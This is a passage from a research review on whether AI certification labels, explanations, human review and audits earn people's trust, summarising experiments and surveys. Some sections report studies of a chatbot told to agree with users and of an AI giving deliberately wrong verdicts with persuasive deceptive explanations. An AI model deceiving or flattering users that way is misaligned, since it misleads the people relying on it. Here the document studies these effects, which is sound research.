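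The order of the ratings also raises a doubt about the effect on unlabelled systems, because half the participants rated the two systems in reverse. If the label stayed with MyJob or the music recommender, as the paper's description suggests, these people rated the unlabelled system before they had seen any label, so the label could not have affected that rating. The whole effect would then have to come from the other half, and the order should have clearly changed the results, but the paper reports no significant difference. Until someone repeats the study with a fixed order, the effect is plausible but not well established.

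Whether unlabelled systems deserve less trust depends on how many vendors apply for certification. Suppose the strict auditor from the earlier signal calculation works in a market where 60% of products are sound. If half the vendors apply, regardless of quality, only about 50% of the products without a certificate are sound, because many sound products have been certified and many unsound ones have failed the audit. Some loss of trust is then justified. If one vendor in twenty applies, the share is 59%, so a missing certificate is almost no evidence that a product is unsound. Small vendors who can't afford an audit would then suffer an undeserved loss of trust.

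People seem to assume that a product without a trustworthiness label is average if nobody points out that the label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label grading their trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth, but not their opinion of the brand. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade.

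A graded label can raise or lower trust, whereas a simple pass mark can lower it only when it is missing. But if grading is voluntary, a vendor that expects a low grade does better without one, because buyers will treat its ungraded product as average. A graded label would work as intended only if weak products had to display it too.

### Labels that made little difference

Other experiments have found no general effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally left trust in AI systems unchanged, though people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the systems more. Seals may help only if people already trust the issuer. The pattern could also arise because some people are more trusting of both institutions and AI.

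In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger kind of assurance, formal verification. This is a mathematical proof that software has a particular property for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only a sample of inputs. For example, a proof could establish that a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money, never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. It would not establish anything else, such as whether the investments will do well.

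In the study, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group was offered a robo-adviser and was told nothing about quality checks. A second group was told that the inspection company TÜV had certified the robo-adviser, and a third that it had been proved correct mathematically. A fourth group was offered a certified human adviser.

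| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

In one study, neither a certificate nor a proof raised trust in a robo-adviser. The study was large enough to suggest that any benefit from the certificate was small, at most about 0.1 points on a five-point scale by a rough calculation from the published averages.

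The paper's title suggests that verification may be "decisive for investment behavior", and Tausch and colleagues treat the higher median as a hint that people act on a proof without realising it. The evidence is weak, because if verification made no difference, chance would still produce a gap between the average investments at least this large more than half the time. Participants also invested imaginary money, so even a clear difference would not have shown what people do with their savings.

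Verification did make people feel that they had a clearer idea of how the adviser worked and what its limits were, even though they had learned only that someone had proved it correct. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood verification seals the least of all the seals they tested. A seal may make people feel that they understand a system better when they don't.

Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier null result, a 2008 study of online shopping that found no effect of labels on trust, possibly because shoppers didn't recognise them or know what they meant. That study's lead author also led a 2016 study, which found that web seals did raise trust.

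One proposed explanation for the mixed results is a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on web seals. Tausch and colleagues describe it as a level of trust above which labels add nothing, though they help products that people trust less. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) instead describes labels as helping most when trust is middling and least when it is very low or very high. Neither version easily explains why de Almeida and colleagues found a large effect and the robo-adviser study found none. In both studies, ratings without a label were just over halfway up the scale, although one question was about MyJob's competence and the other about trust in the robo-adviser.

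The wording is a more likely explanation. People who saw the label in the British study read that experts had verified that MyJob met criteria for trustworthy AI. People who saw the TÜV certificate read that the robo-adviser followed appropriate standards and processes, and then that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The disclaimer is accurate, but it may have cancelled the certificate's effect. A study that showed the same label with and without the disclaimer could settle this. If labels raised trust only when they claimed too much, that would be a problem for certifiers.

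### Who stands behind the label

A label's effect may depend on who issues it. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 papers on who should certify AI and found no consensus. Some authors favoured governments, and others favoured commercial auditors, independent bodies or the companies themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch then ran an online experiment covering four areas in which AI makes decisions. Consumers approved of government certifiers most, and of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones. Approving of a certifier is not the same as trusting a product it certifies, but the ranking matters because commercial firms issue most AI certificates now on sale.

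People also seem to recognise the problem with self-assessment. A 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people used a method like the one in the election audit study. It found that companies gained from auditing their AI, but people valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people from various fields, most of whom had built AI models. The interviewees looked at sample labels that graded models on accuracy and energy use, like the labels on washing machines. They cared about the issuer's credibility but disagreed about who should issue the labels. Some preferred companies to certify themselves, while others wanted a third party.

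Companies can also appeal to outside standards without getting a certificate. In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho had 600 people in Singapore grade short descriptions of AI companies (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, 2025). Each person graded 40 descriptions, and the analysis used the last 27, giving 16,200 grades. The descriptions varied in five features, and the figures below compare the better versions of each feature with the worst.

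| Feature of the company | Effect on its grade |
|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | +1.82 |
| Partly explains how its AI works | +0.87 |
| Sees benefits for society and acts on customers' feedback | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Follows national standards instead of its own | +0.47 |
| Trains its AI on a large amount of public data | +0.43 |
| Makes AI that copes with a variety of complex conditions | +0.14 |

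Outside standards helped, and national and international ones helped about equally. Openness helped about three times as much as either. Prissé and colleagues left certification out because experts thought it still had too little practical meaning, so the study doesn't compare certificates with explanations.

These results are worrying if trust is supposed to reflect quality. A promise to explain the technology raised a company's grade 13 times as much as having AI that worked in difficult conditions. The comparison is a little unfair because even the worst companies had AI that worked in ordinary conditions, and people may not have expected to need more. But the descriptions didn't say whether anyone could understand the explanations or had checked them. A vendor could therefore gain considerable trust by publishing a long technical document, even if applicants never read it.

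### When the label is a warning

In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the label was accurate and the system really was bad. The researchers instructed a chatbot to treat whatever its users had done as reasonable and justified. Then 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with it, in a live chat of eight turns. A quarter of them saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat, in one of three versions:

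- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- The chatbot is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- The chatbot may do this, and such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem slightly less competent and objective. But people who saw them were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can give a false sense of protection, because people may trust a system less while its advice affects them just as much.

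That conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. They reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by only 0.11, which was statistically significant. These effects are too similar to show that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Only one of the four results for the two stronger warnings met the criterion, set in advance, for concluding that a warning made no worthwhile difference to behaviour or beliefs. The study does rule out a large protective effect, which is presumably what legislators who propose such warnings hope for.

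A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing how people act when they see a certification label. A label could raise someone's stated trust in screening software without making them more willing to let it decide about their job.

### Labels on bad systems

Participants knew only what the researchers told them about MyJob, the smart fridges and the robo-adviser, so the labels would have had the same effect if the researchers had imagined terrible systems. Most of these experiments therefore can't show whether a label informs people or merely persuades them. Showing that requires varying the real quality of the AI, which very few researchers have done.

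In one experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by a company that sells AI consulting, reports that some people got a reliable system and others an unreliable one, with or without a certificate. Before people used the system, a certificate raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and made them slightly less watchful. They could not yet know how good their system was, so the certificate raised trust in bad systems as much as in good ones.

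After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most to their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. A certificate on an unreliable system also led to greater disappointment, which lowered trust further. This is encouraging for products whose mistakes people can see. The robo-adviser study found something similar. News that the adviser had made or lost money changed trust far more than any certificate did, though the text participants read partly attributed the result to the market. But the rejected applicant gets one decision and never learns whether it was a mistake, so the certificate still affects her trust regardless of the system's quality.

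OwnYourAI also reports that certificates helped people rely on unreliable systems more appropriately, because they followed correct advice more often. But appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and someone who accepts every recommendation would follow all the correct advice without rejecting any of the wrong advice.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, varied the quality of AI systems in a simulated market. People could make each decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or pass it to one of ten systems, some of which were poor. A system's quality depended on two scores, one for accuracy and one for the data behind it. Some people saw neither score, others saw only the accuracy score, and one group, in a market with many poor systems, saw both.

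Without scores, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor. Showing the accuracy score didn't change how often they used AI, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor ones. This is close to warranted trust, because people shifted their trust from poor systems to good ones.

People who saw both scores mostly avoided the poor systems, but they underused the good ones, passing only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always using those systems. The experiment assumed that the published scores were accurate, so it tested honest disclosure rather than certification.

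### An experiment that would test warranted trust

A better experiment would combine software of known quality with certifiers who can make mistakes. Researchers could build several dozen versions of a program that scores job applications. The sound versions would score only the skills the job needs, and the unsound ones would also deduct points for a career break. Real auditors would test the versions without knowing which were sound. Some auditors would work under strict conditions, with a fixed fee and spot checks, while others would depend on the software's makers for their next contract. Both groups would give the same label to the versions they passed.

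Participants would receive a small sum of money and a job application that included a career break. They could let one version of the software score the application for free or spend part of the money on a human reviewer. They would earn a bonus if the application made the shortlist. Trusting unsound software could then cost them the bonus, but nobody would lose a real job. The main result would be how much more often people relied on sound software than on unsound software, with and without labels.

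Suppose that 60% of the versions are sound, and that the strict and lax certifiers pass the same shares as in the signal calculation. Suppose also that half the participants rely on the software when there are no labels, and that once labels exist, 70% rely on labeled software and 40% on unlabeled software. Finally, suppose that participants can't tell the certifiers apart.

| Share of people who rely on | No labels | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
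|---|---|---|---|
| Sound software | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Unsound software | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| All software | 50% | 62% | 68% |

The lax certifier's labels raise average trust by 18 percentage points, compared with 12 for the strict certifier's. But people who see the lax certifier's labels can hardly tell sound software from unsound, while those who see the strict certifier's labels trust sound software about 17 points more than unsound software. An ordinary label experiment would make the lax certifier look better because it measures only average trust.

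A study of about 1,300 people, half as many as took part in the warning-label experiment, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Each person would judge one version, with participants divided equally between sound and unsound software and between the two certifiers.

The experiment would be more useful if another group of participants could see how often each certifier fails the products it examines. This would test whether people can recognise a strict certifier when given this information. Researchers could also make some of the sound versions worse after certification and leave the labels in place, following the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust. Half the participants would see how earlier applicants with career breaks had fared, and the other half would see only the label, as most real applicants do.

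## Experiments with explanations and human responsibility

A rejected applicant who relies on a certification label is accepting someone else's verdict on the screening software. With an explanation, she can weigh the reasons herself, and if a person is responsible for the decision, she can dispute it with them. Experiments have tested whether explanations or human responsibility make people trust automated decisions more, but fewer have tested whether the extra trust is deserved.

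### Opening an algorithm or explaining it

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, distinguished two aspects of transparency that people usually treat as one. A government algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if the people it affects can get reasons they understand. The study tested both in two scenarios, a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanations raised perceived trustworthiness more than access did, and some of the benefit extended to the human official. However, the effects varied between the scenarios, so reasons that reassure a visa applicant may do less for someone suspected of fraud.

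Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the study in China. Explanations raised trust again, but access mattered too. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore records the outcome as mixed.

Explanations also helped in other experiments, though not always by much. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in fields including health, finance and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the system decide, mainly by improving their general attitude to it. Worries about privacy persisted.

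### Who runs the system

People may also judge an AI system by the organisation that uses it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested this on police use of AI in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The descriptions varied three institutional factors:

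- bureaucratic proximity: the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI
- algorithmic target: the tool predicted where crime would occur or looked for misconduct by officers
- agency capacity: the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or the description didn't mention the subject

On average, only proximity mattered. People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the tool and share their data with it if the sheriff used it, but their support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher, which could be due to chance. Politics explains part of the preference, as Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less.

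The result for capacity is the most troubling. People's trust didn't measurably fall when an agency admitted it couldn't use a tool properly, even though that is a good reason to trust it less with that tool. The admission may have had little effect because every description already warned that such tools might make errors and invade privacy.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the rejected applicant's case. The researchers showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The experiment therefore measured acceptance, in the sense of choosing one system over another, rather than trust. Six features of the systems varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the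 effect of each one separately.

| Feature of the hiring system | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| A human will review a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
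| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Job seekers cared least about an audit, perhaps because it gives an individual nothing to use. But the audit is the only procedure in the table designed to show whether the software treats a whole group unfairly.

The study found no reliable rise in the value of an appeal when a system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%, and it ruled out a change of more than 3 points. If people wanted an appeal only because it could reverse a wrongful rejection, it should be worth about three times as much in the system that makes three times as many of these mistakes. With an average value of 15.6 points, it would rise from about 8 points to about 23. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt think that people may value an appeal partly for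 its own sake, as a sign of respect. They acknowledge that people may instead expect appeals to work badly in a system that makes many mistakes.

Two rows of the table suggest that some of the trust in human involvement is misplaced. If AI screens first and a human chooses among those who pass, the human never sees the people the software rejected, so this arrangement wouldn't help the applicant, whose score fell below the cut-off. Yet job seekers valued it almost as much as having a human make every decision, and the gap didn't widen when the software made more mistakes.

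In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that searches for illegal holiday rentals, either with AI alone or with AI and a human together. People rated the combination higher on two of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, ability and benevolence, and probably on the third, integrity. Those who rated the decision-maker higher for ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer. Whether the AI followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities made no clear difference.

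Two earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues review found that adding a human did not increase perceived fairness. In both, the human only supervised the AI, checking either all of its decisions or just the low-confidence ones. People may want a human to make the decision and see little benefit in supervision alone. They would have some reason to doubt supervision, since Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made the results less accurate by intervening.

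### Who answers for a mistake

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied both sides of the accountability relationship that Bovens describes. In their scenario, AI calculates a welfare payment and staff confirm it. The AI itself, its developers or the officials who operated it had to answer for mistakes, and political leaders, experts or citizens did the questioning.

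The 978 participants, all in China, trusted the arrangement most when officials had to answer and least when the AI did. Trust was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale when officials answered than when developers did. It was about 0.2 points higher when citizens asked the questions than when experts did, although experts are presumably better at judging the answers. The results for acceptance and perceived fairness were similar.

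These effects are small, and they come only from people who passed a check on who had to answer to whom. The researchers excluded about a third of the 1,672 people they recruited because they failed it. In real life, many people might not notice who is responsible even when a letter tells them.

The scenario gave the officials' role but not their names, and nobody signed the decision. A signature might reassure people more, because they could find and blame a particular person. It might also make the official more careful, which would justify some of the extra trust, but an experiment with an imaginary official can't test that.

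### Explanations that persuade without informing

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on police software that makes recommendations to the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that tell people exactly what to do to get the result they want. Explanations of every kind strengthened trust, as shown by people's behaviour and their stated beliefs and intentions. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the effort of explaining, regardless of the explanation's content.

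Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available could make people feel they understood an algorithm, which could then lead them to rely on it without good reason. This suggests that a poor explanation could have the same effect as a good one, even if people don't read it.

Psychologists had found long before that empty reasons can persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. For five copies, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, and 93% agreed when they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", almost the same as with a real reason. But for 20 copies, the empty reason didn't help at all. People may examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, and a rejected job applicant has far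 more at stake than someone in a photocopier queue.

Misleading explanations can do more harm than empty ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to judge whether news headlines or trivia statements were true. Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their answers. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. When the verdict was wrong, adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled.

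The content of the explanations did matter somewhat. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the reasons, even if true, didn't support the conclusion. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is now a very old model, but Danry and colleagues had selected its best ones. They made at least one mistake. Their sample trivia item treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive. The results for headlines don't depend on that item.

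### Reliance on wrong answers

An honest explanation can also mislead people if the answer it supports is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot. Half the answers were right. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

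| What came with the chatbot's answer | Gave the same answer when it was right | Gave the same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with right answers rose more here, so the share of questions people answered correctly rose slightly, from 45% to about 48%. Sources without an explanation raised it to 53%, because people agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People with no help agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed plausible.

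The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right more than about 57% of the time and everything else stayed the same, people would make fewer mistakes overall with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone, but they would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes. That trade-off may suit someone answering trivia questions, but not an applicant who is wrongly rejected.

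The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which chatbots' sources often aren't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

### Explanations that help people find mistakes

Contradictions in an explanation can help readers reject a wrong answer. When the chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer happened to contradict itself, 70% of people went along with it, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues propose software that highlights contradictions so that readers are more likely to notice them.

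Another approach is to show people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 68% and 47%, so people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer.

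The paper's figures don't support its claim that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the AI's full written reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, and they judged exactly as many answers correctly overall as people who saw both sides. Those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, 47%, but with only 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger test.

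*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's overall bias. Participants without expertise decided whether to grant parole to people who differed in sex, ethnicity and record of reoffending, with an AI recommending for or against. Seeing the chart made their decisions fairer. The chart was in effect an audit finding given to the person making the decision. Similarly, a recruiter who knew that the screening software marks down carers could allow for this when reading an application. As in the Swiss label study, however, participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

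### A person at the other end

Nearly all of these experiments test text on a screen. A recruiter who explains a rejection can look up the applicant's record, notice that the applicant has misunderstood, and perhaps get the decision changed. The recruiter also works for the company that rejected the applicant and may want her to leave satisfied. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rejection letters and chatbots than about the people who explain decisions.

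These experiments give employers a reason not to judge explainers by how satisfied people are. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated 83% of one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% of two-sided ones. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards to defend the answer. A company that rewarded high ratings could end up with staff who are good at defending bad decisions.

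The finding about sources suggests that recruiters could do the job better by going through the evidence with applicants, since many people won't check evidence they have to look up themselves. The applicant would learn more from seeing that she lost eight points for her career break and missed the cut-off by four than from a fluent account of how carefully the company chooses its staff.

A large employer could test this properly. Recruiters would telephone a random half of rejected applicants to explain the decision, and the other half would get the same reasons in writing. All of them could appeal. Independent reviewers who didn't know which applicants had received a call would then recheck every rejection. If the calls informed people, applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected would appeal more often after a call than after written reasons, and the rest would appeal less often.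 If the calls reduced appeals equally among wrongly and rightly rejected applicants, the recruiters would only have calmed people down.

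## Surveys of whom people would trust to check AI

Experiments record how people react to a label or explanation they have just read, while surveys ask them directly which checks they want, who should carry them out and what would raise their trust. Most people want someone to check AI, but they agree much less on who it should be.

### Support for checks

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation. 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10. Some of this support may be shallow, because few people would object to a responsible entity and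 respondents weren't told of any drawbacks in the question.

Support for AI safety rules remains high when survey questions mention possible delays. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of American adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% of 1,928 British adults polled in late 2025 agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if this slows things down, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director, ran the poll, and Parker uses the results to argue for stricter regulation.

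In June 2026, 89% of 1,690 American adults surveyed supported independent third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before release, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

### Who should do the checking

The RAND survey also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The other choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many people, but others may have distrusted every candidate, and the survey had no "don't know" option, so the two groups can't be told apart. Among people who gave one of the other answers, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

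Running an AI system is also a different job from checking it. A respondent who wanted a company to run its own models and an outside auditor to test them could not say so in answering the question.

In Gallup's 2025 survey, where people could choose more than one tester, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports a newer wave of the survey, with 3,152 adults in June 2026. Trust in AI was still low and had hardly changed, although more people were using it.

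The phrase "independent experts" appeals to people partly because they can imagine whichever experts they like. When a survey names specific kinds of overseer, support is split among them. For *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Just Capital, an organisation that studies how companies can earn public trust, asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 who should monitor AI safety. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, came first with 23%. A coalition of AI companies got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and an association of industry leaders under congressional oversight 11%. The sample was not random, so these figures are less reliable than Gallup's. Just Capital also attributes the 23% to daily users of AI, but the figure almost certainly covers all respondents, because 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition.

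British opinion is divided too. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024. When asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it. People under 45 leaned towards companies and those over 55 towards regulators. The two answers are compatible, since a company can be responsible for the safety of its AI even if a regulator checks it.

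Many people have no view on who should oversee AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a third of Americans were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead AI regulation. In the Verasight poll, more than half had no opinion on whether the government or the developer Anthropic was the better judge of a model's safety.

| Survey | What it asked | Leading answer | No opinion |
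|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release (several answers allowed) | Independent experts, 72% | – |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024 | Who should be most responsible for safe use (several answers allowed) | Independent regulator and AI companies, 58% each | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Whether federal or state government should lead on regulation | Federal government, 52% | 33% |
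| Verasight, June 2026 | Whether to trust the government or Anthropic more to judge a model | Government, 30% | 56% |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Who should monitor AI safety | An agency like the FDA, 23% | 20% |

The Verasight result is striking because the same people had overwhelmingly supported outside review. But the question behind that result referred to a particular situation that many of them hadn't followed, and it didn't offer an independent reviewer as an answer.

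### Government or industry

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used paired choices, as the experiment with American job seekers did. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether they gave authority to the government or technology firms, and whether they were national or international.

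People preferred government authority to self-regulation on average, but only by about three percentage points. Putting safety before innovation made a proposal 12 points more likely to win. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People preferred government authority when the proposals concerned AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference when they concerned AI in the workplace, the closest of the study's three subjects to the rejected applicant's case.

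The study didn't offer an independent auditor as an option, so it can't show whether people would prefer one to a government agency. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from the US and the UK and found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern AI, and often not much trust in governments either. An "independent" body may appeal to people who distrust both. It may appeal less in Southeast Asia, where people are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

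### What people say would raise their trust

The largest survey on this subject is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It included more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Respondents said whether each of eight conditions would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

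| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains its employees in safe use | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
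| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), third-party assurance ranked last, though three-quarters of people still agreed with it. KPMG, one of the four big audit firms, would gain from demand for assurance, but this result does little to help it sell the service. According to the report, the university team led the design, data collection and analysis.

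In the British survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing against AI decisions came next with 65%, and 61% chose information about how AI had made a decision about them. In the Just Capital survey, 55% of Americans said they would trust AI models more if developers slowed down so that each release could be evaluated more carefully.

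In all these answers, people are predicting how they would react to a check they haven't seen, and they may be wrong. Someone who says an audit would raise her trust in hiring software might never hear of the audit, or might hear of it and doubt the auditor. The percentages also show how many people say their trust would rise, not how much it would rise. If 74% of people each gained a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale and the rest stayed the same, average trust would rise by only about 0.07 points.

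Few people have any real checks in mind when they answer. In the global survey, 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force there a few months earlier. Probably even fewer people know of an audit. Only 18% of people in the British survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, so few are likely to have heard of an audit of such a system.

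This low awareness also weakens a popular argument for regulation. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people who considered existing safeguards adequate were much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67, and concluded that effective regulation is important for AI adoption. But 43% of people considered the safeguards adequate, while only 17% knew of any rules. Most of the satisfied people therefore knew of no rules, and may simply be trusting people who assume that someone oversees AI.

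### What people understand by assurance

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a British government study by Thinks Insight & Strategy, helps explain what people mean by their survey answers. Its 35 participants each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The sample is too small to estimate national percentages, but large enough to find out which words confuse people. The participants had not heard of "AI assurance", but they soon understood it by comparing it with car safety tests and inspections of schools and financial firms.

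The researchers rated how well people understood terms about certification, and how reassuring they found most of the others.

| Term | Rating | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | High | An official body has checked the product and approved it |
| Safety testing | High | A practical check, like tests of seat belts and airbags |
| Accreditation | Medium | Much the same as certification, or jargon |
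| Audit | Medium | A thorough, regular check, but they wanted to know who does it and what it covers |
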